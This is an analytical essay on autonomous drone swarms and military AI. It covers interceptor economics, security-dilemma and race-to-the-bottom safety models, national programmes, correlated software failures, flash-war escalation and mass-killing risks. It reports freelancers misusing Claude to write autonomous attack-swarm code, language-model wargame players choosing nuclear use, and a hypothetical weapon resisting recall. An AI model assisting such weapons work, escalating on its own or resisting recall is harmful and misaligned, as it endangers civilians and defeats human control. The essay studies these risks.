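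Earlier warning can give people some of that time back. Ukraine built a network of microphones to detect approaching drones. In mid-2024 the American general James Hecker said it had nearly 10,000 sensors, at $400 to $500 each. Detecting the jet ten kilometres further out would give the defending crew another 97 seconds. Commanders can also approve automatic fire in advance against anything that flies like a drone within a small zone, much as a ship's captain does with a Phalanx gun. They then have to keep their own aircraft out of the zone.

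The evidence from Ukraine is weaker for the pressure to act quickly than for jamming. A Shahed drone flying to a distant city may be in the air for hours, and much of the defenders' difficulty is in tracking it and getting an interceptor close enough. A person's decision to shoot need not take much of that time.

### Large numbers exceed the supply of pilots

Ukraine's defence ministry bought more than 1.5 million first-person-view drones in 2024 and planned to buy 4.5 million in 2025, or about 12,300 a day. If each crew can launch ten a day, about 1,230 crews flying daily could use them all, which seems possible for a large army. Pilots are in shorter supply when many drones have to attack at once, because each pilot can steer only one at a time. Armies also have to replace experienced pilots killed by the enemy.

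Russia has responded partly by training more people. Bondar reports that Russia expects to need a million drone specialists by 2030, including civilian ones. Private drone schools add new drone models to their courses faster than state schools do, and their instructors pass students' experience back to engineers. Training takes time and money, but it keeps a person at the controls of each drone.

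Software such as Swarmer's is a compromise that lets a crew of three fly up to eight drones. The crew can still approve every strike, but each person has less time to look at each target.

Using drones in large numbers does not always require software that chooses targets. Foreign Affairs' *Losing the War of the Future* (2026), also by Scharre, reports that Iran launched over 4,400 drones in a 39-day war with the United States, or about 113 a day. An army can send drones like the Shahed to coordinates that a person has chosen, without a pilot for each one. This works against a fuel depot or a radar on a fixed mast, but not against a truck that may have left by the time the drone arrives.

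### Cheap interceptors reward automatic defence

Estimates of a Shahed's price mostly fall between $20,000 and $50,000, while a modern Patriot missile costs about $4 million. On the night of 7 September 2025, Russia launched 810 drones, some of them decoys. Firing one Patriot at each would have cost over $3.2 billion, while the drones, at $35,000 each, would have cost about $28 million.

Ukraine therefore developed interceptor drones, some of which cost about $2,500. If one in three hits its target, the defender spends an average of $7,500 on interceptors for each drone it stops, or about $6 million for 810 drones. Money is then much less of a constraint, but each interceptor still needs a pilot. In July 2025 President Zelensky set a goal of at least 1,000 interceptors a day, and a force that uses that many has a strong reason to automate the chase.

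Automatic defence is also easier to accept than automatic attack, because the target is an uncrewed machine. The main dangers are falling debris and accidental strikes on friendly or civilian aircraft. A person can still choose the target and let software finish the chase, which requires less flying skill but no less attention.

In *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, McAuliffe (2026) fears that such incentives will remove humans from targeting completely. This had not happened by September 2026. The photograph with her article shows a Ukrainian soldier remotely controlling a P1-SUN interceptor on 1 September.

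### The security dilemma as a game

The political scientist Robert Jervis described the security dilemma in 1978, in which many of the steps a state takes to become safer make other states less safe. Scharre applies the idea to automation. If one side automates to react faster, the other has to follow to keep up, and both may end up with less control and no advantage.

A simple game shows the logic. Two rivals, A and B, each choose between restraint, which keeps a person in the engagement, and autonomy. Each cell lists A's payoff first and B's second. The numbers are illustrative, and higher is better.

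| | B chooses restraint | B chooses autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| A chooses restraint | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A chooses autonomy | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B chooses restraint, A gets 4 from autonomy and 3 from restraint. If B chooses autonomy, A gets 2 from autonomy and 1 from restraint. Autonomy is better for A in both cases, and the same holds for B. Both therefore choose autonomy and get 2 each, although mutual restraint would have given them 3 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

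Suppose accidents, such as attacks on the user's own troops, cut the payoff for being the only side with autonomy from 4 to 2.5. Mutual restraint becomes stable, because a side that expects restraint from its rival gets 3 from restraint and only 2.5 from autonomy. But mutual autonomy is stable too, because a side that expects autonomy from its rival still gets 2 from autonomy and only 1 from restraint.

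The outcome then depends on trust. If A thinks B will choose restraint with probability *p*, A expects a payoff of 3*p* + (1 − *p*) from restraint and 2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*) from autonomy. Restraint is better only when *p* is above two-thirds. A side that sees a 50% chance of its rival automating will therefore automate, even though both would prefer mutual restraint. Inspections or shared information could raise *p*, but they would need to reveal what a weapon's software does, because two Molniya drones of the same model can differ in whether they need a pilot.

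The result depends on which payoffs accidents reduce. The example lowers only the payoff for sole use, which makes sense if the payoff of 2 for mutual autonomy already accounts for accidents. If it doesn't, and accidents also lower that payoff by 1.5 for each side, it falls to 0.5 and restraint becomes the better choice whatever the rival does.

Repeating the game can also help sustain restraint. In the original game, a side that breaks mutual restraint gains 1 in that round. If the rival responds with permanent autonomy, that side then gets 2 instead of 3 in every later round. It therefore has no reason to break restraint if it values each round at least half as much as the one before. But the rival can respond only if it notices the change, and an army can change a drone's software without altering anything an observer could see.

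Real states have more than two choices. A country might automate homing and air defence but require human approval for attacks on people. The game also has only two players and treats each as a single decision-maker, whereas manufacturers, generals and finance ministries want different things. The payoffs include harm to civilians only if one of the players cares about them.

The assumed payoff of 4 for being the only side with autonomous weapons may also be wrong. The Ukrainian unit that tested ten autonomous drones and then dropped the method probably judged that its drawbacks outweighed its military value. The payoff may have risen since, as recognition has improved and jamming has spread.

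States sometimes fall into the trap. Scharre mentions poison gas in the First World War, which Germany developed partly because it feared French work on gas. Soldiers on both sides suffered more, and neither side gained much. He also compares armies with stock-market traders whose fast programs can set off sudden crashes. A regulator can make every trader pause when prices move too quickly, but states have no regulator and would have to agree on a pause themselves.

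### How a race can erode testing

A rival's progress can make an army rush its testing as well as its attacks. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled the trade-off between speed and safety in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), for teams competing to build the first powerful AI. They noted that the model could also apply to other technology races where finishing first brings a large advantage.

In the model, *n* teams each have a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ. Each chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds. Here *e* measures enmity, and when *e* is 1, a rival's success is as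 bad for a team as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Lowering *s* by a tiny amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth *se*, so the expected gain is ε*se*/μ. The cost is a greater risk of disaster if the team would have won anyway, which is ε times its 1/*n* chance of winning. Gain and cost balance when

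*s* = μ/(*en*)

or at complete safety if that formula gives more than 1. More teams and more enmity both reduce safety. A larger μ increases it, because skill then decides the race more often and cutting corners helps less.

The table gives the probability of disaster from the model's formulas when μ is 2.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
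|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Information makes the race more dangerous here because a leader that knows a rival is close behind cuts precautions to stay ahead. With full information, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the level of enmity. At full enmity (1), a lead of 0.3 gives a safety level of 0.3 and a 70% chance of disaster.

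A later model, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, finds that teams compete less when they discover they are far apart in capability, but may cut corners when they discover they are close. Publishing an estimate of a rival's drone programme could therefore ease or intensify a race, depending on the size of the gap.

Weapons differ from the technology in this model because an arms competition has no single finish and a faulty drone does not reduce everyone's payoff to zero. If the drone's victims are mostly civilians on the other side, the army that built it may give little weight to the harm, so its incentive to test is weaker than the model assumes. But an unreliable weapon may not win battles. Scharre points out that armed forces have strong institutional reasons to want equipment that works in harsh conditions, and often build it more robustly than commercial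 products.

Military programmes skip tests under pressure. Four crashes during the development of the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft with tilting rotors, killed 30 service members. Government investigators found that schedule pressure had led the programme to run only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition. That condition later caused one of the four crashes, in April 2000, which killed 19 people. The manager blamed a funding deadline for the haste, so the case shows the danger of rushing tests, but not that competition with a foreign rival caused the rush.

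Learned software makes skipped tests more dangerous, because it can fail in ways that engineers do not yet know how to look for. It also changes more often. DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026) reports that Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, who helps plan the Pentagon's forces, said in April 2026 that drones and defences against them were evolving within weeks instead of the years usual in defence production. If testing a version takes three months and a new one arrives every three weeks, an army must either use versions it has not fully tested or fall behind the enemy's changes.

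American rules still require senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use, although the deputy defense secretary can waive this for urgent military need. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the Pentagon's independent office for operational testing from 94 people to 46. In his AI strategy of January 2026, he told the department to accept that moving too slowly was riskier than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not fully do what its users intend. These decisions leave fewer people to check weapons and add pressure to approve them, but they are not evidence that any particular autonomous weapon has skipped a test.

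Russia does much of its testing in combat. Bondar describes a pattern in which volunteers build a drone, units try it at the front, and the state pays for mass production only if it works. She adds that Russia has kept using and developing the V2U despite civilian casualties. Ruzic (2026), in *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, argues that pressures like these push America's adversaries towards more lethal choices than Western procurement allows. This argument may hold for how often a weapon hits its target, but combat is a poor test of whom else it hits, because the army using it may never find out or may not care.

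### National programmes

The Pentagon has renamed and reorganized its drone effort several times. In 2023 it announced the Replicator initiative to field thousands of cheap, expendable drones, mainly to counter China. By 2025 the initiative had stalled, without steady funding or a permanent office in the department, according to a commentary in Defense One (2026). The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) absorbed it late that year. An official told Breaking Defense (2026) that the group is a "pathfinder" that tests companies' drones and the software for coordinating them.

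The DAWG received $225.9 million in fiscal 2026, and the Trump administration asked for up to $54.6 billion for 2027. This increase of more than two-hundredfold is partly due to accounting. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request combines all spending on uncrewed systems, including training and maintenance. A fairer comparison uses the Pentagon's requests for both years, which rose about fourfold, from $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in 2026 to $53.6 billion for autonomy, drones and related logistics in 2027. These categories may not match exactly.

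Williams (2026) reports in *Under new management* that Hegseth put a single manager in charge of offensive and defensive uncrewed systems in July 2026. On 30 September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command with powers like those of an armed service. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command to fuse and enhance military drone* (Vincent, 2026) describes Project Agincourt, a team that is to prepare the command over the following year. The team wants operators and companies to adapt weapons together in short cycles, and it wants more of the money and decisions to sit closer to front-line units. This could help soldiers report faults quickly, but it also moves decisions away from the offices that usually check them.

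The Autonomous Warfare Command does not exist yet, and the Pentagon plans to ask Congress for the necessary law. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports the timetable that Project Agincourt's leaders issued on 30 November. Guidance to the armed forces and direction on robotics careers are due by 4 December, consultation with Congress about the command's powers by 31 December, and the nomination of a commander by 7 January 2027. The command should reach an initial capability by 1 October 2027. If Congress does not act, the leaders wrote, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". The command's mission includes "winning the cost exchange", the same calculation that led Ukraine to cheap interceptors.

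Money and a new headquarters may not produce working swarms quickly. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) doubts that the American military can adopt AI as fast as officials promise, especially in physical systems, and Replicator's record supports that doubt.

Russia's plans are broad, though its swarms have so far been modest. A presidential decree of May 2024 lists uncrewed systems, autonomous vehicles and AI as critical technologies. Bondar reports a target of 130,000 large drones a year and an expansion of Russia's AI computing capacity from 0.073 to 1 exaflop by 2030. Russian developers adapt models that others have released, including Meta's Llama and China's Qwen and DeepSeek, rather than trying to match the leading American and Chinese AI laboratories. More than half of 705 AI-related components recovered from Russian drones came from companies headquartered in the United States, while China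 supplied less than 9%. Export controls have evidently not cut off Russia's supply of ordinary commercial chips.

China has shown swarms mostly in demonstrations. In 2017 the state-owned electronics company CETC flew 119 small fixed-wing drones as a group, and in 2020 one of its research institutes launched drones from tubes on a truck. In January 2026 state television presented a system that it said let one soldier control more than 200 drones. Such broadcasts are evidence of what China wants others to believe it can do, but they do not show how the drones would cope with jamming or how much of an attack that soldier would control.

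Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes private developers based in Russia who used its AI model Claude to write and test software for a swarm of attack drones. The work, which began in mid-May 2026, included coordination between drones, target recognition and guidance for the final approach. A small language model on board was to decide whether a drone attacked, observed or returned to base. The developers designed the system to select targets, including people, and detonate the warhead without human approval.

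They trained its recognition software on footage of combat in Ukraine and listed Russian equipment as friendly. They tested the swarm in simulation and loaded some of the code onto real circuit boards, but Anthropic does not report a flight. One module was meant to locate enemy drone operators from their control signals, which suggests a reason for autonomy besides jamming, since a pilot's transmissions may reveal the crew's location.

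Anthropic judged that the developers were a small freelance team, not a state body. Of nine accounts linked to them, eight had done only ordinary freelance work. The developers said that Russia's defence ministry and two state technology programmes had funded them, but Anthropic could not verify this. The company banned the accounts, but a ban does not remove the software from the developers' computers. The same report covers three Chinese cases, none of which involved a swarm. In one, a researcher with apparent links to the Chinese army's Academy of Military Sciences built software for planning attacks on air defences and changed the default scenario to twelve targets in Taiwan.

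The Russian case is good evidence that a handful of people can now attempt such a project, though it is weak evidence about what Moscow can field. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) quotes Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, as saying that models would have been worse at improving drone or missile software a year earlier. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) found in tests that models could do some military tasks that only scarce experts could do before. Two governments that agreed on restraint would therefore also have to control developers who work for neither of them directly.

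### Is it an arms race?

Scharre argued in 2021 that "arms race" was the wrong name for military competition in AI. He wrote that AI is a general technology, more like electricity than a missile. He also applied the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition of an arms race, in which two or more comparable rivals increase military spending abnormally fast because of their rivalry, not domestic politics. Wallace considered spending growth of 4 to 5% a year after inflation normal and growth above 10% a sign of a race. In fiscal 2020 the Pentagon spent about $5 billion on AI research and development, roughly 0.7% of its budget.

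He repeated the argument in a later interview with 80,000 Hours, where he said AI made up barely 1% of the Pentagon's budget and described an "adoption race" between the United States and China. CEPA, a Washington think tank, objects to the term "arms race" for a different reason. It argues that people who declare one are usually pressing for more spending or criticising whoever is in charge.

The American figures have moved towards Wallace's threshold. The $53.6 billion request for autonomy and drones is about 3.6% of the full defence request, though much of it would buy drones that people fly by remote control. According to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026), the full $1.5 trillion request is 42% larger than the previous year's budget.

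But $350 billion of that depends on a separate bill under a special budget procedure, and *'A terrible risk'* (Novelly, 2026) reported in June that senators doubted it would pass. Without that money, the increase would be about 9% before inflation, just under the threshold. A Senate committee's bill moves nearly $69 billion of the one-time money into regular funding (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Defense, 2027*). If Congress passed it along with the rest of the regular request, the increase would be roughly 15%.

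Wallace's definition also requires a second country's military spending to grow faster than his threshold. China's official defence budget grew quickly in 2025, by 7.2%, but that is below the threshold, and outside analysts think the official figure omits a good deal of spending. Russia's military spending rose by 38% in 2024, according to the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, but Russia was fighting a war and would have needed more shells and soldiers in any case. Scharre's objection about spending still holds for the United States and China, though it is weaker than in 2021.

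Since 2022, Russia and Ukraine have changed their drones in direct response to each other, and both have tested weapons that choose targets without a link to an operator. Scharre notes that biologists use "arms race" for this kind of competition, in which predator and prey keep adapting and neither gains a lasting lead. He thinks a competition in speed could develop the same way and leave both sides worse off. The competition over jamming in Ukraine has already followed this pattern.

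## Accidents, escalation and mass killing

An army that changes its drones every few weeks will send some of them into combat before its engineers know how they fail. A failure might kill civilians or the army's own soldiers. It might also start fighting that neither government ordered between two states that are not yet at war. Even a swarm that worked perfectly could be dangerous, because it would let a few people kill on a scale that has usually required many people.

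### Failures in unfamiliar conditions

Developers often test recognition software on data that resemble its training data too closely. Colijn and Podar describe the common practice of splitting one collection of examples at random, training on one part and testing on the other. If every picture in the collection shows trucks in summer, software that scores well on the test may still fail to recognise trucks in snow.

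*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) explains how this can happen even with varied training data. In its example, a weapon learns from images of many climates, but engineers test it only in temperate parts of Europe. Each adjustment that improves its European results may make it worse elsewhere, and nobody notices until the army sends it to the tropics. The example is hypothetical, like most in this literature, but civilian developers have often seen software fail after changes that a person would hardly notice.

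A weapon can also become more dangerous when only the mix of objects around it changes. Suppose its software detects 95% of military vehicles and mistakes 1% of civilian ones for military. In an area with 50 military and 950 civilian vehicles, it picks out about 47 military vehicles and 10 civilian ones, so roughly one target in six is civilian. If the enemy withdraws and leaves 5 military vehicles among 995 civilian ones, it picks out about 5 military vehicles and 10 civilian ones, so about two-thirds of its targets are civilian even though its error rates haven't changed.

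Drones that share information can turn one mistake into several. If one drone labels a bus a military truck and broadcasts the bus's position, nearby drones may fly over and, because of the first drone's report, accept a doubtful match that they would otherwise have rejected. A test with ten drones may also not show how a hundred will behave. The V2U group attack reported in May 2025 might be an example of unforeseen group behaviour, if no person ordered it.

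Colijn and Podar also warn that a weapon might resist a recall order that conflicted with its goal of defending a position, but they support this only with an invented scenario. A jammed radio would also block the recall and is a much more familiar problem.

### Faults that every unit shares

Suppose an army launches 1,000 drones and each has a 1% chance of attacking the wrong target. If the errors are independent, an average of 10 drones will err per launch. More than 20 will err in less than 0.2% of launches, and the chance that all 1,000 will err is 1 in 10²⁰⁰⁰.

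Now suppose that all the drones run the same software, with a flaw that appears in 1% of conditions, such as low sun on wet roads. The average is still 10 errors per launch, but 99% of launches have no errors, and in the other 1% all 1,000 drones err together. Such a swarm has a 60% chance of completing fifty launches without an error, so its commander could easily come to trust it.

Real swarms probably fall between these extremes. If *n* drones each err with probability *p*, and the correlation between any two drones' errors is ρ, the standard deviation of the number of errors is

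√(*np*(1 − *p*)(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ))

For 1,000 drones with a 1% error rate, the standard deviation of the number of errors is about 3 when the errors are independent and about 100 when they always coincide. A correlation of just 0.01, which would be very hard to notice in a pair of drones, raises it from 3 to 10.

Testers can't find a shared flaw by flying more drones at once, because all the drones in one exercise meet the same conditions. To have a 95% chance of encountering a flaw that appears in 1% of conditions, they need about 300 exercises, each in different conditions.

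Shared flaws also weaken cross-checks. Suppose a drone may attack only if a second drone agrees, and each is wrong 1% of the time. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 1 in 10,000 cases. But two drones running the same program and observing the same bus may nearly always make the same mistake, which would raise the rate to close to 1 in 100.

An army could mix drones that run different software, although programs trained on the same images may make the same mistakes. It could also send 50 drones first and check what they hit before launching the rest. This would limit the damage from a shared flaw to 50 mistaken strikes, but the army would lose surprise, and jamming might prevent anyone from seeing the results.

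People make shared errors too. In 1999 an American bomber dropped five bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because planners had mistaken it for a Yugoslav military supply agency. One advantage of software is that engineers who find a flaw can correct it in every copy, whereas an army has to retrain its soldiers.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) agrees with Scharre that militaries want their systems to work, and notes that the difficulty of validating AI has been a major obstacle to its adoption in the American military. But he writes mainly about nuclear forces, where a mistake could be disastrous for the country that made it. A cheap drone that hits a bus in enemy territory does its owner much less harm.

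There is no publicly confirmed case of an entire armed swarm failing at once. The closest precedents involve older automated systems, such as the Patriot batteries that shot down allied aircraft in 2003. The arithmetic is an estimate of how much harm a shared failure could cause, not of how likely one is.

### Flash war

A flash war is a conflict that escalates through the reactions of automated systems before people can stop it. The name comes from the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices fell by 5 to 6% within minutes and rebounded almost as quickly. American regulators traced the crash to a fund that was selling $4.1 billion of futures contracts through a program set to make up 9% of trading volume, whatever the price. Fast trading programs bought the contracts and sold them to one another, which raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster. Prices began to recover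 after the exchange paused trading in the contracts for five seconds.

Even very simple programs can interact this way. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) mentions a biology textbook whose price on Amazon reached $23.7 million in April 2011. The biologist Michael Eisen, who tracked the price, found that one seller's program set its price slightly below a competitor's, while the competitor's program charged about 1.27 times the first seller's price. Each round raised both prices by about 27%. At that rate, a $40 book would reach $23.7 million after 56 rounds. Neither seller could have found the problem by testing its own program alone.

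Two patrolling swarms could get into a similar loop. Suppose each is programmed to move closer when the other approaches. A drone in one swarm swerves toward the other to avoid a bird, the second swarm moves closer, the first does the same, and within seconds one gets close enough that the other opens fire.

The comparison with the stock market understates the danger of war in some ways. After 2010, American exchanges began pausing individual stocks whose prices moved too fast, and the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania suggests a similar safeguard for military AI. An army could build automatic pauses into its own swarm. But rival states have no regulator, as Altmann and Sauer point out, and a side that pauses alone may lose its machines. Armies also cannot undo a missile strike, whereas the exchanges cancelled thousands of the most extreme trades of 6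 May.

In other ways the comparison exaggerates the danger. A trading program can send thousands of orders a second at almost no cost, but a drone has to fly to its target, carries little ammunition and can attack only what is within range. Two swarms might destroy each other in minutes, but people would still have to order an air campaign or an invasion, unless governments had automated those decisions as well. A flash battle therefore seems much more likely than a flash war, and the greater danger may be how governments respond to the battle.

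### Crisis stability

During the Cold War, strategists called a crisis stable if neither side had much to gain by attacking first. Altmann and Sauer apply this idea to swarms.

A calculation shows why the advantage of striking first matters. Suppose a commander sees signs that a rival's swarm is about to attack. Striking first starts a war in which the commander's side loses 30 points. If the commander waits, that side loses nothing if the alarm is false and 100 points if it is real. If the alarm has probability *p* of being real, the average loss from waiting is 100*p*, so striking first looks better once *p* exceeds 30%. If the commander could spread out their own swarm so that being attacked first meant losing only 40 points, waiting would be better until *p* reached 75%.

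Altmann and Sauer fear that swarms would make hesitation more dangerous and leave almost no time to check an alarm. Two swarms near each other might have a fraction of a second to react, and the side that waited could lose its machines. Software would have to decide whether a flash was a rocket or sunlight reflecting off metal, and whether a sudden turn was an attack or a malfunction. Nobody could test beforehand how the two swarms would interact.

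They contrast this with false alarms of nuclear attack during the Cold War, which had causes such as sunlight reflecting off clouds and training tapes accidentally loaded into the warning system. Officers had 10 to 30 minutes to check a warning of missiles and several hours to check one of bombers. Horowitz recalls the most famous case, in 1983, when the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov reported a malfunction to his superiors instead of an American attack.

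People do not always catch such errors. In 1964, bad weather and false radar returns led American forces to report a North Vietnamese torpedo-boat attack that apparently never happened. As CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024) recounts, the report helped draw the United States directly into the Vietnam War.

Swarms may also tempt governments to attack deliberately. Altmann and Sauer argue that an attacker would risk few soldiers and little money, while the defender would struggle to stop small machines coming from many directions. A swarm might damage the antennas or sensors of a rival's nuclear forces. Even if such an attack was unlikely to disarm the rival, the possibility of it would increase distrust between nuclear powers. Altmann and Sauer accept that a low price alone does not make a weapon more likely to be used, and that swarms could provoke each other only if both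 sides had them.

According to CNAS, the United States and China already have strong reasons to strike first at sea. The larger navy usually wins, and a smaller navy that fires its missiles first may become the larger one within minutes. The two countries have made little use of their military hotlines and would probably disagree about whose waters an incident took place in. But CNAS notes that few major wars have started by accident.

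Horowitz doubts that leaders will give machines so much control, because they want to decide for themselves whether a conflict escalates. Faster detection could give them more time to think. In his view, nuclear powers that are confident their weapons would survive a first strike have less reason to take risks with automation. But he acknowledges that there is too little evidence to settle the matter. The use of autonomous drones in Ukraine provides little evidence either way, because Russia and Ukraine were already at war when they began using them.

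### Wargames about escalation by machines

Researchers have used wargames because there is no crisis between rival swarms to study. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Wong and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, reports on one such game. In the scenario, which Wong describes in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), China is the dominant power in its region, the United States, Japan and South Korea are trying to counterbalance it, and everyone has AI and autonomous weapons. The researchers wanted to know whether a conflict could escalate at machine speed.

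In the game, the speed of the autonomous systems caused escalation that nobody had intended. Players also changed how autonomous their weapons were to show resolve, which presumably left them with less control when they needed it most. People were among the casualties, and Wong says the first deaths made it "a different game". The researchers had wondered beforehand whether machines might destroy one another without anybody caring. RAND concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at interpreting an opponent's signals, especially signals of a wish to de-escalate.

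RAND calls the study exploratory, and a single game can't show how often such escalation would happen. It is also hard to know whether the players would have escalated anyway, because there was no matching game in which people controlled every weapon. The result shows that experts can find such an escalation plausible, which is useful for planning, but it is not evidence about real software because the machines behaved as people in the game expected machines to behave.

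In a newer exercise, CNAS and the Hoover Institution imagined a crisis in the South China Sea six years in the future. Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* reports that, in the scenario, the United States sent a carrier group to support the Philippines, and both the United States and China deployed many uncrewed aircraft, ships and submarines. The organisers were testing proposed safety rules for these machines and did not measure how often the machines caused escalation. The participants concluded that the United States would benefit from following the rules even if China did not.

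Other recent games use language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared such models with 107 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. It found broad agreement but clear differences in individual choices.

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026), AI players ran two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute. When the players set their own goals, they avoided war, even after the researchers gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. When the researchers told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. An earlier study by Kenneth Payne found tactical nuclear use in 95% of its simulations.

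League and Dawson ran only a few games of each kind. Their players could make any move they liked, whereas Payne's players chose from a menu, so the goal may not explain the whole difference. Language models are also a poor guide to a swarm's control software. Still, if a single instruction can change the outcome this much, the "AI escalation" seen in a wargame may partly reflect the goals its designers chose.

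### Losing machines instead of people

In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia took no visible action. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) argues that countries generally show more restraint after losing a drone than after losing a crewed aircraft, because the loss causes less anger and creates less need to deter further attacks.

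He tested this by randomly assigning 28 people with military experience to seven teams. Each team had 30 minutes to plan a response after a fictional country shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft. Four teams lost an unarmed Predator drone, and the other three lost a plane and its crew of four. None of the teams that lost a drone recommended military strikes. They preferred measures such as diplomatic protests, threats of sanctions and fighter escorts for later flights. All three teams that lost a crew recommended strikes. If three of the seven teams would have chosen strikes whichever aircraft they lost, the chance of random assignment producing this exact split was 1 in 35.

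Seven teams is a small sample, and they were responding to a written scenario, not to a live opponent. Lin-Greenberg also expects restraint to weaken if a country keeps losing drones. But a survey experiment with military officers supported his findings, and RAND's game is consistent with them, since the mood in the game changed when people began to die in it.

It is less clear whether this restraint would apply to autonomous swarms. Lin-Greenberg's drones had remote pilots, and his teams had half an hour to decide whether to retaliate. A swarm that returned fire automatically would retaliate before anyone could choose restraint. Simmons-Edler and colleagues imagine an autonomous border patrol that mistakes warning shots for an attack and fires back. If the patrol killed soldiers, their government would be under more pressure to respond than if it had lost only machines.

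Governments may also take more risks if they expect to lose only machines. UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, warns that armed drones may make governments more willing to use force. Lin-Greenberg accepts that drones can make confrontations easier to start, but argues that they also make them easier to contain. In his later book, described in MIT SHASS's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, he writes that drones "create new rungs on the escalation ladder".

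The overall risk depends on how these two effects balance. Suppose crewed aircraft cause two incidents a year, each with a 10% chance of leading to a wider conflict. The expected number of wider conflicts is then 0.2 a year. If drones cause ten incidents a year with a 1% chance each, the expected number falls to 0.1. But automatic return fire could easily raise the chance per drone incident to 3%, which would bring the expected number to 0.3.

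### Killing on a large scale with few people

Mass killing has usually needed many participants. In the Rwandan genocide of 1994, killers murdered at least half a million people, often with machetes and clubs. The political scientist Scott Straus estimates that about 200,000 people took part. Leaders who plan such a crime have to recruit and control the killers, some of whom may refuse, warn the victims or change sides. In August 1991, Soviet special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament building, which helped defeat an attempted coup.

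Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that autonomous weapons remove the need to recruit many people for a large attack. If no weapon needs its own operator, the number that one person can launch depends on money. In his 2021 Reith Lectures for the BBC, Russell said that a shipping container could hold a million small lethal drones. He predicted that autonomous weapons would become cheap, selective weapons of mass destruction. Unlike a nuclear bomb, they could kill only the men of a city, or only people who appeared to belong to a particular ethnic group, and leave the buildings standing.

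Zachary Kallenborn, an American analyst of drone warfare, has argued since 2020 that some armed, fully autonomous swarms should count as weapons of mass destruction because they could cause mass harm and their users could not control them well enough to spare civilians. Russell is more worried about weapons that can select their victims, whereas Kallenborn is more worried about weapons that cannot do so reliably. A government trying to wipe out a minority would want accurate selection, but a terrorist group attacking a crowd might not care.

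Such weapons could also spread more easily than nuclear ones. Altmann and Sauer point out that they need no uranium ore or centrifuges, and that anyone can copy stolen software. Hamas, Hizbullah and the Islamic State had already used armed drones by 2017, and crude recognition software would be enough for a group that did not care whom it killed. A small team can now attempt to write even a swarm's software, as the freelancers whom Anthropic caught did.

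Unlike such groups, repressive states own factories and hold photographs of their citizens, and their victims have no air defences. These states would still need technicians and guards, any of whom might refuse, but a ruler can find a few hundred loyal specialists more easily than 200,000 killers.

### Payload, range, supply and defence

Physical limits are a problem for Russell's container of a million drones. A standard 40-foot container holds about 68 cubic metres, which leaves 68 cubic centimetres for each drone, roughly the size of a hen's egg, with no space for packaging or launch equipment. The armed drones used in Ukraine are many times larger.

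Altmann and Sauer estimate that drones measuring tens of centimetres or less would have limited power and could carry a few hundred grams at most. A charge of that weight can kill someone nearby or damage an antenna, but it cannot destroy a building. Because the drones can't fly far, someone would have to bring them close to the target. A larger aircraft could carry them there, but it would be easier to detect and shoot down.

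Drones that need no pilots still need people to buy or build them, then store, charge, arm and transport them. If one worker can prepare ten an hour, 10,000 drones take 1,000 hours of work. Large purchases of drones and explosives may also attract police attention.

Defenders can use many measures against drones, including nets, fences, lasers and microwaves, and people can often shelter indoors. But jamming the control link would not stop an autonomous drone, and most cities have few of the other defences in place. A surprise attack on a crowd would therefore be much more dangerous than one on a prepared military base.

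In 2024, Ukraine bought more first-person-view drones than Russell's container would hold. Drones have killed many people in that war, but far fewer than one per drone launched. Many failed to reach their targets, and many others attacked vehicles or soldiers under cover. The war shows that the number of drones launched is a poor guide to the number of deaths, but it does not give a reliable upper limit on deaths in an attack on unprotected civilians, who would be easier to kill.

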